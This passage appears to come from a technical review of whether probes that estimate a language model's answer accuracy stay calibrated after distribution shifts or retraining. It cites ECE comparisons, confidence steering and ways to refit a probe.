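If the shift w · δ is 1 for every answer, an estimate of 0.73 becomes 0.88, but the answers keep the same order. Rescaling the estimates on a few graded examples would correct them. If the shift differs between answers, the ranking can also get worse, and the developer has to refit the probe.

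Xi and colleagues' results don't show which of these happens, because they applied the frozen probe only to the original model's answers. One of their checks shows that a probe can lose calibration even when the model's weights stay the same. They fitted probes to answers sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and applied them to more varied answers sampled at 1.5. For Ministral, the average ECE was 0.100, compared with 0.054 for a probe fitted at 1.5. For Qwen, the two were about the same.

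Xu, Wang and colleagues expect their estimator to go out of date, so they retrain it on new answers after each update to the answering model. The estimator takes the answers as text input, so it has to adapt only to changes in the answers. A probe inside the updated model would also have to adapt to changed activations.

Miao and Ungar provide some evidence that directions still work after the weights change. They applied steering directions from base models to the instruction-tuned versions. With α at −0.75, the direction lowered the instruction-tuned Llama's average stated confidence from 88% to 11%. However, this direction controls stated confidence, and the direction that tracks accuracy may be less stable.

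To test directly whether the original probe still works after retraining, a developer could apply it to the retrained model's activations and compare its results with those of a probe refitted on the same activations. A developer who has kept the original weights can also run the original model over the new answers and apply the probe to its activations. This avoids the change in features but requires a second pass, and the probe may still need recalibrating if the answers have changed.
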